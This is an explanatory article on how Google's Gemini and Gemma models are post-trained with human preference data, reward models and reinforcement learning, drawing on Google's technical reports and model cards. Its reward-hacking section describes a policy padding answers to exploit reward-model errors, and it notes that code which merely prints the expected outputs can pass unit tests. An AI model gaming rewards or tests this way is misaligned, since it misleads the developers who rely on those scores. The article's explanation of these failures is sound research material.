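# Human feedback and reward modeling in Google's Gemini and Gemma models

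## How human judgments become a training signal

Initial training on very large collections of text and other media gives Google's Gemini and Gemma language models fluency and broad knowledge, but it does not reliably make them answer the user's question, follow instructions or decline dangerous requests. Google trains these behaviors in post-training, the phase after initial training, partly by using human judgments. Raters, who usually work for contractors, read two answers to the same prompt and record which one is better. Google trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgments by scoring answers, and then adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

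Customers use Gemini models through Google's apps and services and cannot download the weights, the numbers, set during training, that determine what a model writes. Google publishes the weights of Gemma models, which are smaller, so outsiders can run, alter and study them. The two families share methods. The Gemma Team (2024) wrote in the first Gemma report, *Gemma*, that it had trained its reward function "similarly to Gemini". The Gemma reports are therefore useful evidence about Gemini, though they cannot establish what Google did for any particular Gemini model.

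### The models and their documents

Google's longest accounts of training are its technical reports, which cover Gemini 1.0, 1.5 and 2.5 and each Gemma generation. *Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, 2025) also covers Gemini 2.0. The main public account of Gemini 3 Pro is the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (Google DeepMind, 2025), a short summary in a standard format. Gemma 4 has both a model card and a technical report. The download page for one Gemma 4 model, Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, offers the weights under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

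Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google announced Argon, the first Gemini 4 model, in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) on 30 September 2026. He announced its general release on 13 October in a second post with the same title (2026). The most complete document on Argon is Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Kavukcuoglu introduced the next model, Carbon, in *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) on 28 October and announced its availability to customers in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (2026) on 10 November. *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (2026) followed on 12 November and *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) on 18 November.

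| First release | Models | Weights | Main document |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Gemini 1.0 | closed | technical report, 2023 |
| February 2024 | Gemini 1.5 | closed | technical report, 2024 |
| February 2024 | Gemma 1 | published | *Gemma*, 2024 |
| June 2024 | Gemma 2 | published | technical report, 2024 |
| December 2024 | Gemini 2.0 | closed | *Gemini 2.5*, June 2025 |
| March 2025 | Gemma 3 | published | technical report, 2025 |
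| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 | closed | *Gemini 2.5*, June 2025 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | closed | model card, November 2025 |
| 2026 | Gemini 3.1 to 3.8 | closed | separate model cards, February to September 2026 |
| April 2026 | Gemma 4 | published | model card, April 2026; technical report, 2026 |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | closed | *Safety & Security Report* and model card, October 2026 |
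| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | closed | launch posts by Kavukcuoglu, October and November 2026 |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | closed | launch post by Kavukcuoglu, November 2026 |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Neon | closed | launch post by Kavukcuoglu, November 2026 |

*Model cards*, Google DeepMind's index of its model cards, shows when each card last changed, so Gemma 1 appears under February 2025, a year after its release. The newest entry is dated 5 November 2026, before the general release of Carbon, and Argon is the only Gemini 4 model listed.

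### From example answers to preference data

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to imitate the answers by raising the probability, at each point in an answer, of the word that comes next. The answers can come from people or from other models, and the Gemma Team used both. After this stage, the model replies to prompts in roughly the right manner.

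Imitation is limited because an example shows the model one acceptable answer, but not which of two other answers is better or by how much. Good examples also take skill and time to write, whereas many people who could not write a clear explanation of inflation can tell which of two explanations is clearer. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, therefore describe RLHF as a technique for goals that are hard to write down as an explicit formula.

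The comparisons form the preference data. Each record holds a prompt, two answers and the rater's choice. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* specifies the same format for business customers' data, a prompt with a "preferred" and a "dispreferred" response. That page covers customers adapting Gemini with their own data, not how Google originally trained the model, but it shows how little a record contains. Suppose a user asks why the sky is dark at night. Answer A is short and correct, answer B is livelier but contains a mistake, and the rater picks A. The basic record includes the choice but not the reason for it. The reward model has to infer from patterns across many thousands of such records whether accuracy, brevity or tone decided the choice.

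### Fitting the reward model

A reward model is usually a language model modified to produce one number for a whole answer instead of probabilities for the next word. Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025) call this design discriminative in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*. A base model reads the prompt and the answer, and a small additional network turns the result into a score. Here, r(A) and r(B) are the scores of answers A and B.

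Raters supply choices and no scores, so the developers need a rule that connects the two. The Gemma Team used the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. The further r(A) rises above r(B), the closer the probability comes to 1. Training then needs a measure of how badly the scores fit what the rater did, and the standard choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual preference:

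loss = −ln P(preferred answer beats rejected answer)

If answer A scores 1.2 and answer B scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8. Sigmoid(0.8) is about 0.69, so the reward model predicts that a rater will choose A about 69 times in 100. If the rater chooses A, the loss is −ln 0.69, or about 0.37. If the rater chooses B, which had a predicted probability of 0.31, the loss is about 1.17. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over all records, which pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down. The push is proportional to the probability the model gave to the rejected answer, 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second, so the model changes most when its prediction was furthest from the rater's choice.

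The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 5 to both leaves the prediction unchanged, so a score of 1.2 means nothing by itself. The formula also places all answers to a prompt on a single scale. If 69 of 100 raters prefer A, the best-fitting difference is 0.8, whether the whole group leans slightly towards A or 69 people like it and the other 31 find it offensive. Lambert and colleagues raise a related worry about whose values a model encodes when it is trained on the pooled judgments of many workers. They prefer to treat a reward model as a target for optimisation rather than an accurate picture of what people value.

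### Optimising the policy

In reinforcement learning, the model that Google wants to improve is called the policy. It normally starts as a copy of the model produced by SFT. In each round, the policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. No person reads these answers. The reward model is useful because it lets a fixed set of human comparisons guide training on far more answers than raters could judge.

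The standard objective has two terms:

maximise: average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second is the KL penalty, which uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. To compute the divergence, one divides each answer's probability under the policy by its probability under the starting model, then averages the logarithms of these ratios over the policy's answers. The result is zero if the policy has not changed, and it grows as the policy moves towards answers that the starting model would rarely have produced. The number β sets how strongly the penalty counts against the score.

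The result depends heavily on β. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, the starting model writes each half the time, and their scores are again 1.2 and 0.4. The policy that maximises the objective multiplies each starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. It writes the better-scoring answer 69% of the time with β = 1 and more than 99.9% of the time with β = 0.1. With a weak penalty, the policy therefore almost always writes the better-scoring answer, even though the difference in scores is modest and may be partly error.

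The penalty also keeps the model's answers close to the kind of text that the reward model scores most reliably. Raters have typically compared answers from the starting model or similar ones, so scores for very different text are extrapolations. In its account of RLHF, the Gemma Team mentions "a novel reinforcement learning algorithm" but gives no objective, so the formula above is the common form of the method and not a record of any one Google training run.

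### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the reward score by exploiting its errors, without giving better answers. For example, suppose raters choose the longer of two answers in 60% of comparisons because, in the answers they see, the longer one more often includes a fact the user needs. Length is easier for a reward model to detect than usefulness, so the fitted model may give extra points for length itself.

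A policy trained against those scores can learn to pad its answers. Suppose a correct answer of 150 words scores 1.2, while a 400-word version with the same facts, a restatement of the question and a summary scores 2.0. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model predicts that 69% of raters would choose the padded version, although most might well find it tiresome. Reinforcement learning then makes padding more frequent, which raises the average reward without improving the answers, so the correlation between reward and quality that held in the original data breaks down. The original comparisons did little to prevent this error, because the starting model seldom padded its answers and raters hardly ever saw a pair that differed only in padding.

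Lambert and colleagues note that the method assumes, among other things, that a higher measured reward corresponds to better behaviour. That assumption fails for the padded answer. A KL penalty slows the drift towards such answers, but it applies to every departure from the starting model, including beneficial ones. Zhong and colleagues attribute this fragility mainly to reward models' poor performance on text unlike their training data and to mismatches with human judgment. The remedies they survey include correcting rewards for length and using ensembles of reward models.

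### Three sources of reward

Reinforcement learning requires a numerical score for each answer, which can come from something other than a model of human preferences. The Gemini Team included human preference data in Gemini 2.5's post-training dataset and listed reward modeling as a stage alongside supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In the same account, the team reported a focus on "verifiable rewards and model-based generative rewards".

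The team did not define "generative reward". Zhong and colleagues use the term for a language model that acts as a judge, which is probably what it means here. The judge receives the prompt, one or more answers and sometimes a list of criteria, and writes a verdict. Developers can also take a score from the probability that the judge's next word names answer A. They can change the criteria by editing the instructions, without a new round of human comparisons. However, the judge's mistakes become part of the reward, and a policy can exploit them just as it exploits those of a fitted reward model.

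A language model can also be used one step earlier, as an autorater that chooses between two answers in place of a human rater. Its choices become preference data for an ordinary reward model. Zhong and colleagues trace the practice to a 2022 experiment in which Yuntao Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used a language model's choices for harmlessness and people's choices for helpfulness. The use of a reward model therefore doesn't show how much of its training data came from people.

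A verifiable reward comes from a check, such as whether a program passes its unit tests or a final answer in mathematics matches the known one. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a language model from outside Google, explains that every prompt in the model's reinforcement learning data allowed an automatic test of correctness. Training could therefore do without a learned reward model, whose noise might have overwhelmed the useful signal. Checks can still have gaps, since a program that merely prints the expected outputs will pass its tests. The larger limitation is that checks don't suit every subject, and a unit test can't determine, for example, whether a letter of condolence is tactful.

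These differences affect how much one can infer from Google's documents. The Gemini Team reported using more computing power for reinforcement learning in Gemini 2.5 but did not say how much went to each source of reward, so the increase is not, by itself, evidence that the team used more human feedback.

### Ratings that train and ratings that test

Developers collect human comparisons both to train models and to evaluate them. Raters may compare two answers side by side in either case, so a statement that Google used human raters does not show whether it used their judgments for training, evaluation or both.

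The Gemma Team used human judgments for both training and evaluation. For training, it collected preferences from raters and fitted the reward function to them. Separately, it had raters compare candidates for release with Mistral 7B v0.2 Instruct, a model of similar size from the French company Mistral. These comparisons measured the finished model and supplied no reward during its training. On about 1,000 prompts that tested instruction following, raters preferred the 7-billion-parameter Gemma 1.1 model 52.2% of the time, preferred Mistral's model 29.8% of the time and called a tie 18.1% of the time. With ties split evenly, the team reported a win rate of 61.2%.

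Some ratings influence a model through engineers' decisions, without being used as a reward. The Gemma team also had a large language model compare Gemma's answers with those of a baseline model, and used the results to select the supervised fine-tuning data, adjust training settings and limit reward hacking.

Public leaderboards are the easiest place to confuse human judgments used for evaluation with those used for training. On LMArena, since renamed Arena, visitors vote between answers from two anonymous models, and the site turns the votes into scores. The Gemini Team reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had gained 122 points over Gemini 1.5 Pro, directly after describing its reward modeling and reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* page lists the largest Gemma 4 model at 1,452 points in April 2026, against 1,365 for the largest Gemma 3. The scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula,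 scaled so that a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A lead of 122 points predicts that voters will choose the higher-scoring model about 67% of the time, and a lead of 87 points predicts about 62%. These scores are evidence that voters prefer the newer models' answers, but they do not show that Google trained on the votes. They also cannot isolate the reward model's contribution, because many parts of training changed between generations.

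For one set of internal safety evaluations, the Gemini Team gave the model's developers general findings but withheld the individual prompts to prevent overfitting, where a model improves only on the test items. Testing on unseen prompts does not remove a bias shared by the raters who supply the training judgments and those who judge the finished model. If both groups tend to prefer long answers, a model that has learned to pad its answers will also win the test comparisons.

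## What the Gemini 1.0 report discloses

The Gemini Team published *Gemini* (2023), its technical report on Gemini 1.0, on 6 December 2023. The models came in three sizes, Ultra, Pro and Nano. The team described the models' post-training in four paragraphs headed "Instruction Tuning", inside a chapter on responsible deployment. In a footnote, it promised to give more details before the general release of Ultra, the largest model.

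Google opened Ultra to paying subscribers on 8 February 2024. That day, in *Bard becomes Gemini* (2024), Sissie Hsiao, the Google vice president in charge of the chatbot, linked to an updated report and wrote that Google had refined the model with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, "based on human feedback". The longer text appeared on the preprint server arXiv in April 2024. Google's original link to the report now leads to the longer text instead of the first version.

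The revised version has a separate chapter on post-training. The team distinguished Gemini Apps models, tuned for Google's chatbot, from Gemini API models, tuned for developers building other products. It also divided post-training into four stages, added several human comparisons between models and expanded the account of safety training.

Some results also changed. In one test, people fact-checked answers from Gemini Pro with and without training aimed at factuality. With the training, the share of inaccurate answers fell from 7.9% to 3.4% in the first version of the report and from 6.7% to 3.8% in the revised one. The team described both drops as a halving, although the second was a 43% reduction. The revised figures are for the API variant of Pro, which may explain the difference. In both cases the factuality training combined SFT with RLHF, so the figures do not isolate the reward model's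 contribution.

### A reward model with several scores

The first version of the report contains the most specific statement about the reward model's design, but the revised chapter on post-training omits it. The team trained a "multi-headed reward model", using a weighted sum of scores for helpfulness, factuality and safety. In such a design, one network processes the prompt and the answer, and several small output layers, called heads, each produce a separate score.

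The weights can decide which answer scores higher. Suppose they are 0.5 for helpfulness, 0.3 for factuality and 0.2 for safety. A lively answer with an error in it scores 2.0, 0 and 1.0 on the three heads, for a total of 1.2. A duller but accurate answer scores 1.0, 1.5 and 1.0, for a total of 1.15. If the developers change the weights to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the lively answer gets 1.0 and the accurate one 1.2, even though the raters' judgments are the same. By choosing the weights, the developers decide how far helpfulness can make up for inaccuracy. Google has not published the weights.

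The team chose the proportions of its training data by trying different mixtures on smaller models and measuring helpfulness and harm. It found that the results carried over well to larger models. The team also considered it critical to balance the reward model's data between requests the policy should refuse and requests it should help with. If nearly all the data on sensitive subjects favoured refusals, the reward model could learn to score any refusal highly, and the policy would then decline harmless requests about medicines or knives.

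In the revised chapter, the team wrote about "RMs" in the plural and did not mention heads. Google may have replaced the multi-headed model with several separate models, or the plural may refer to successive versions.

### Prompts and demonstrations

The first of the four stages is collecting prompts. A prompt can be a single question or the latest turn of a longer conversation, and the team wanted both. Vendors created some prompts, third parties licensed others to Google, and "synthetic approaches" produced more. The team did not present this list as complete, so Google may also have used conversations from its chatbot, which was called Bard until February 2024.

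The team used the same prompt collections to gather example answers, collect raters' feedback and run reinforcement learning. A gap in the prompts can therefore affect every later stage. For example, if they include no requests for a tenancy letter in Portuguese, no one writes an example letter, no rater compares two of them, and the policy is never trained to write one.

The second stage is SFT on demonstrations. Human experts wrote some of the target answers, and models generated others. People revised or reviewed the model-written answers "in some cases", so some apparently entered the data without human review. For instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, the team generated examples and edited them until they complied.

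To train the API models in other languages, the team partly relied on examples translated from English. It first filtered out prompts that don't translate well, such as a request for a poem in iambic pentameter. At least three raters then judged each translated prompt-answer pair, and the team kept the pair if a majority found the translation accurate. Google disclosed no comparable rule for the judgments it used to train the reward model.

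### What the raters were asked

At the third stage, raters gave their preferences between candidate answers to a prompt and feedback on individual answers, and the team trained the reward model on the results. The criteria included creativity, safety, factuality, and other capabilities and targets that the team did not name. The team said it used comparisons because, for many capabilities, rating answers is easier than writing an ideal one.

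Feedback on individual answers can record errors that a comparison misses. If a user asks for the boiling point of ethanol and both candidate answers are wrong, a rater can still prefer the clearer one, and the preference record would look the same as if both had been right. A separate mark for factual errors would show that both were wrong. Such marks might have trained the factuality head of the multi-headed model, but that is an inference, since Google did not explain how it combined the two kinds of feedback.

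The team found from experience that the usefulness of the feedback "greatly depends on the prompt selection and the sampling strategy" that produces the candidate answers. It gave no figures and did not describe its own strategy, but the finding seems plausible given the arithmetic of reward modeling.

### Why the choice of prompts and answers matters

Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk, and two answers both give about seven minutes. A rater who must choose between them will pick more or less at random. The reward model cannot learn from that choice whether accuracy matters, because the answers are equally accurate.

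A toy reward model illustrates this with two adjustable weights, one for correctness (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if not) and one for length in hundreds of words. Both weights start at zero, so the model gives each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, each training step changes a weight in proportion to the probability the model gave the rejected answer, here 0.5, and the difference between the two answers on that weight's feature. With a step size of 1, three comparisons have the following effects.

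| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Change in correctness weight | Change in length weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct, 40 words | correct, 41 words | 0 | −0.005 |
| correct, 40 words | wrong, 40 words | +0.5 | 0 |
| correct, 240 words | wrong, 40 words | +0.5 | +1.0 |

A reward model learns almost nothing from a pair of near-identical answers, and the little it does learn comes from an incidental difference of one word. It learns the right lesson from a pair that differs only in correctness. When the correct answer is also much longer, the model learns to reward length too, although the rater may not have cared about it. An unlucky way of sampling answers can therefore create a length bias that a policy later exploits by padding its answers.

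The choice of prompt also matters because it affects how often two answers differ in correctness. If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, two independent answers differ in correctness with probability 2p(1 − p). This is 50% for a question that the model gets right half the time, but only about 2% for one that it gets right 99% of the time. In the second case, 1,000 comparisons would include only about 20 that pair a correct answer with a wrong one. Questions that the model almost always gets wrong are just as unhelpful. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) draws a more general distinction, in a discussion of RLHF, between preference data of very little use and data that could greatly improve a model's answers.

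In a separate experiment, described in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), Google DeepMind researchers had Gemini Nano write 100 candidate answers to each prompt and compared several ways of picking the two to be judged. The ordinary method picks two at random. The best method, double Thompson sampling, used a reward model that also estimated its own uncertainty, in effect a family of slightly different reward models that all fit the data so far. The researchers drew one member of the family at random and took the answer it scored highest, then drew others until one gave a different answer the highest score. This method needed far fewer comparisons than random picking to reach high performance.

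It also did better than picking the pair whose outcome was most uncertain. Dwaracherla and colleagues explained that this approach can waste comparisons on refining the score of an answer already known to be poor. The answers in an informative pair must therefore differ, and both must have some chance of being the best.

A reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro made the choices in place of human raters, picking at random with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula. Real raters get tired, misread answers and apply different standards, so the savings with people could be smaller. The experiment supports the Gemini Team's finding that sampling matters, but it doesn't show how the team sampled answers for Gemini 1.0.

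### The feedback loop

The fourth stage is RLHF, which the Gemini Team presented as a cycle. Reinforcement learning "continually pushes the boundaries" of the reward model, which the team improves through evaluation and further data collection.

The padded answer from the discussion of reward hacking shows how such a cycle can work. The reward model scored a concise, correct answer 1.2 and a padded version 2.0, so the policy learned to pad. Raters comparing the policy's current answers now see padding constantly. Suppose 80% of them prefer the concise version. To fit these new comparisons, the reward model has to score the concise answer about 1.4 higher than the padded one, instead of 0.8 lower. The team retrains the reward model on the old and new comparisons together, and another round of reinforcement learning no longer rewards padding.

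The optimised policy exposes the reward model's errors by exploiting them, but new comparisons correct only the errors that raters notice. If raters like padding or find a false statement convincing, their comparisons reinforce the mistake, and the next round strengthens it. Each set of comparisons also covers only the kinds of answers that the latest policy writes, and more optimisation can produce other kinds.

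The team reported that the process led to "progressive improvements in both" models. It did not disclose how many rounds it ran, how much data it added in each round, or whether the policy started afresh each time.

A later experiment at Google DeepMind gives some idea of how much fresh comparisons help. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model on choices by a simulated rater, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. In the simplest setup, the starting model produced all the answers to be compared. In a periodic version, the researchers gathered choices in batches of 25,600, using answers from the newest policy for each batch. After each batch, they retrained the reward model and the policy from their starting points on all the data so far. In the online versions, they updated both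 models after every 64 prompts.

The best online method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the performance that the simplest setup reached with 200,000. It also picked pairs according to the reward model's uncertainty, so the tenfold reduction is not due to fresh answers alone. The same simulated rater made the choices and judged the final answers, so the experiment measured how quickly a policy learns one fixed set of preferences. With frequent updates, earlier online methods improved for a while and then deteriorated sharply. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive amount to every reinforcement signal.

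### Safety data

The Gemini Team trained the models on general data and on prompts likely to draw out harmful answers. It listed about 20 types of harm, including hate speech, ungrounded medical advice and suggestions of dangerous behaviour. Policy experts and engineers wrote prompts based on failures they had seen, and language models generated more from policy instructions and keywords. Automated red teaming, in which software searches for prompts that make a model break the rules, found more prompts.

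People wrote some of the answers to these prompts for SFT. Others came from a recipe "loosely inspired" by Constitutional AI, a method that Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022, in which a language model revises answers to follow written principles. The Gemini Team used versions of Google's content policy as the principles, and a language model revised answers and chose between candidates. The principles varied with the type of harm. On elections, for example, they encouraged a neutral point of view. The team then trained Gemini to imitate the resulting answers, so a language model's revisions and choices influenced Gemini without passing through the reward model.

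According to the first version, the recipe dealt with a majority of the harmful text cases that Google itself had identified in Gemini Pro, with no perceptible loss of helpfulness. Google gave no percentage. Text-only safety examples did not work for harmful prompts that combined text and images, so the team had to create separate examples for those prompts.

To train the reward model on safety, the team selected prompts and answers based on observed failures and its list of safety policies, collected preferences about them, and added these to the reward model's general training mixture. The team did not specify who gave the preferences, but it was probably people, since the team described the work as reinforcement learning from human feedback.

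The two kinds of preference can conflict. In one of Google's examples, a user asks for a credible-looking web page stating that the Earth is flat. An older version of Bard writes the page, while the Gemini model declines, points to scientific sources and suggests clear labels in case the page is satire. Google described Gemini's answer as "safer and more helpful", but a rater who considered only whether the user got the requested page would choose Bard's. Google did not disclose what it told its safety raters or how many of their judgments it put into the mixture, both of which affect how the reward model scores answers to such requests.

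### The measured gain from RLHF

The Gemini Team reported several human comparisons as a side-by-side score. Raters saw two models' answers to the same prompt without knowing which model had written which. The team converted each rating to a number between −1.5 and 1.5, positive if the rater preferred model A and negative if they preferred model B, and averaged the numbers. Unlike a simple win rate, this score reflects how strongly raters preferred an answer.

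Google compared two chatbot versions of Gemini Pro, one trained with SFT and RLHF and the other with SFT only. On image-understanding tasks, the model with RLHF scored +0.223 ± 0.06. Google did not state whether 0.06 is a standard error or the half-width of a confidence interval. Even if it is a standard error, a 95% interval would run from about 0.11 to 0.34, so the result is clearly above zero either way.

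An average score of 0.223 could correspond to different win rates. If every rating had been at one end of the scale or the other, raters would have preferred the RLHF model about 57% of the time. If every rating had been a mild preference, worth 0.5 in either direction, they would have preferred it about 72% of the time. For comparison, on coding prompts, the chatbot with Ultra scored 0.13 ± 0.02 against the chatbot with Pro, and the chatbot with Pro scored 0.19 ± 0.03 against Bard running on PaLM 2, Google's previous language model. The gain from RLHF on images was similar in size to the gain from a better underlying model on code, although the tasks differ.

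The figure for answers about images is the only one in the Gemini 1.0 report that isolates the effect of RLHF. It shows that raters liked the answers better after RLHF, but the answers may not have described the images more accurately. For text, Google claimed "further gains over SFT alone" but gave no number.

The first version of the report contains other human comparisons, which the team replaced with factuality results in the revision. Raters preferred Gemini Pro to PaLM 2 in 65.0% of comparisons for creative writing and 59.2% for following instructions, and found it safer in 68.5%. The two models differed in both initial training and post-training, so these percentages don't isolate the effect of RLHF.

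### What Google left out

Both versions of the report omit much of what an outside researcher would need to reproduce the reward model or judge the quality of its data. For several of these details, Google gave a related fact about testing or another system.

| Detail | What Google disclosed |
|---|---|
| Number of comparisons used in training | none given; more than 100,000 ratings in safety tests of the Gemini Advanced chatbot |
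| Number and location of raters | none given; Google considered gender presentation, age and ethnicity for "certain" data and evaluation projects |
| Agreement between raters | none given; a majority rule for translated SFT examples |
| Instructions to raters | the names of some criteria |
| Size of the reward model | none given; for AlphaCode 2, a separate programming system, Google fine-tuned Gemini Pro as a reward model |
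| Reinforcement learning algorithm | none given, and no objective or KL penalty |

Google did disclose one term of its contracts, that vendors must pay data workers at least the local living wage.

The rate at which raters agree would be especially informative, because it limits how accurately any reward model can predict their judgments. Suppose two raters who judge the same pair of responses agree 70% of the time, and every pair is equally difficult. Each rater then sides with the majority view about 82% of the time, since 0.82² + 0.18² is about 0.70. A reward model that always predicted the majority view would therefore match only about 82% of individual judgments. Without the agreement rate, readers can't tell whether a reward model with 75% accuracy is weak or close to its limit.

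The number of comparisons used for Gemini 1.0 would mean little without the sampling strategy, which the Gemini Team called important but did not describe. In the experiment by Asghari and colleagues, 20,000 comparisons could be as useful as 200,000, depending on where the answers came from and how the researchers used the comparisons.

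## What later Gemini reports and model cards disclose

After Gemini 1.0, the Gemini Team's main description of post-training became much shorter. In its 2024 report on Gemini 1.5, the team wrote that it had tuned the models on instructions paired with suitable answers and then on human preference data, and it referred readers to the Gemini 1.0 report for more information. The reference suggests that the method had not changed much, but the team gave no new account of the stages from collecting prompts to RLHF.

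LearnLM, a version of Gemini adapted for teaching, is an exception mainly in what Google disclosed about its evaluation. In a December 2024 report, the LearnLM Team explained that it had put instructions describing the desired teaching style into its training examples and added these examples to Gemini's post-training mixture. Expert raters preferred the resulting model to Gemini 1.5 Pro, on which it was based, by an average strength of 13%. The team described these comparisons at length, but they tested a finished model.

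### Post-training in the Gemini 2.5 report

The next technical report, *Gemini 2.5*, has two paragraphs on post-training and a more specific passage in its safety chapter. In the two paragraphs, the team credited its progress since Gemini 1.5 to "a consistent focus on data quality" in supervised fine-tuning, reward modeling and reinforcement learning. The team used the model itself to help at these stages, which it said allowed "more efficient and nuanced quality control".

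The team did not say which jobs the model did. It might have checked whether example answers followed their instructions, or flagged comparisons in which the rater seemed mistaken. The second use could matter a great deal to a reward model. Suppose every careful rater would prefer answer A to answer B, but 20% of the records show the wrong choice because raters slipped. The best-fitting difference between the reward model's scores for A and B is then ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. Suppose also that a language model judges the same pairs, is right 90% of the time and makes its mistakes independently of the raters. If the developers keep only the records on which the rater and the language model agree, they lose 26% of the data, but the share of wrong records falls from 20% to under 3%. The best-fitting difference rises to about 3.6, which gives the policy a much clearer signal.

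The gain depends on the raters and the model making independent mistakes. If both favour long answers, they will agree on the padded one and the filter will keep the record. Filtering by agreement also discards cases where people are right and the model is wrong, which are the records the model could learn most from.

The team also increased the computing power for reinforcement learning, "allowing deeper exploration and refinement of model behaviors", and combined this with the focus on verifiable rewards and model-based generative rewards. It makes sense to combine these changes because longer training gives a policy more opportunity to find errors in a fitted reward model, whereas a sound unit test remains sound however long training lasts. The team also reported that changes to the algorithm had made longer training more stable, but did not name the changes.

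The team wrote that Gemini 2.5 had also learned from more complex environments, including some that require tool use and several actions in a row. For programming, the team collected varied engineering tasks, with applications including multi-step work across whole code repositories. A person comparing two such attempts would have to read dozens of edits in each, while a test suite can often give a result in minutes. Gemini 2.5 also "thinks" before answering by writing out intermediate reasoning. The team used reinforcement learning to train it to reach more accurate answers this way, and verifiable rewards are well suited to that goal.

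### How a generative reward differs from a scalar score

A conventional reward model outputs a single number, which does not show which patterns in raters' choices produced it. A generative reward model writes text before developers extract a number.

Suppose a user asks for a vegetarian dinner for four that takes less than 40 minutes and contains no nuts. A judge checking these criteria might note that the recipe has no meat, serves four and takes 35 minutes, but uses ground almonds. If the developers define the reward as the share of criteria met, the recipe gets 0.75. The reward used in reinforcement learning is still a number, but an engineer who doubts it can read how the judge arrived at it.

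Written reasoning also lets the judge do more work on a difficult answer, for instance by adding up the cooking times. Each score then takes more compute, because the judge has to write perhaps hundreds of words, while a conventional reward model only reads the answer once. The verdict can also vary between attempts. If a judge passes a borderline answer 60% of the time, a single pass-or-fail verdict has a standard deviation of 0.49. Averaging 16 verdicts reduces it to about 0.12 but takes 16 times the compute. A conventional reward model normally gives the same answer the same score every time, though that score may be wrong.

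The two kinds of reward also fail in different ways. A judge with the four criteria above gives a tedious recipe and an appetising one the same 0.75, because none of the criteria covers appeal. A model fitted to human choices can learn to reward appeal without a written criterion, but it can learn to reward padding in the same way.

The Gemini Team called its newer rewards "more sophisticated and scalable" but did not disclose whether it had trained its judges on human preferences. A reward computed without a human rater may therefore still depend on earlier human judgments.

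Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) contains one example of Gemini judging outputs outside training. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well models fix bugs in real software, Google had the model make several attempts and then re-scored them "using the model's own judgement". This improved the submitted answer without changing the model's weights.

### Reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback

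The safety chapter of *Gemini 2.5* has the report's only step-by-step description of how human comparisons become a reward. The Gemini Team called the method reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback (RL\*F). The reward combines the outputs of two models. The Data Reward Model learns from human preference data, as in ordinary RLHF. The Critic is a prompted language model that grades answers "according to pre-defined rubrics". The Critic fits the usual definition of a generative reward, although the team did not use that term.

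Prompts came either from people talking to a model or from one model talking to another. The team aimed to cover its safety policies and the common uses of Gemini, but did not state what proportion of prompts came from each source. Automated red teaming is an example of the second source. Gemini models acted as attackers, trying to draw unsafe or unhelpful answers from the model under test. Other Gemini models, some fine-tuned for the task, scored the results, and the attackers used these scores as a reward to improve their attacks. The system could produce thousands of informative examples an hour for each area of behaviour, and the team used its findings to create training sets quickly.

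For each prompt, the team then used "custom data generation recipes to surface a representative sample of model responses". This is slightly more than the team disclosed about sampling for Gemini 1.0, but it did not describe the recipes. A representative sample shows raters the answers the model tends to write, but it seldom includes rare failures. If the model breaks a safety rule in one answer out of 200, only about 1% of randomly drawn pairs contain one safe and one unsafe answer.

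Adversarial prompts help solve this problem. In automated red teaming, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced dangerous-content violations at a rate of 24.3%. If every prompt produced violations at that rate, about 37% of answer pairs would contain one safe and one unsafe answer, and raters could give the reward model many more useful comparisons for the same work.

People gave feedback on the sampled answers, "often comparing multiple potential response candidates for each query". Comparing several at once can be efficient, because a rater who ranks four answers implicitly decides six pairs after reading only four texts. The six decisions are not independent, though, so a rater who misreads one answer may get three of them wrong. The team did not say whether raters ranked all the candidates or only picked the best.

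The Data Reward Model "amortizes" these preferences, in the team's word, by spreading the work of judging over all the answers it scores later. The Critic needs no additional data, and the team could revise its rubric without retraining the policy. Developers usually have to collect new comparisons and refit the Data Reward Model to correct a fault in it.

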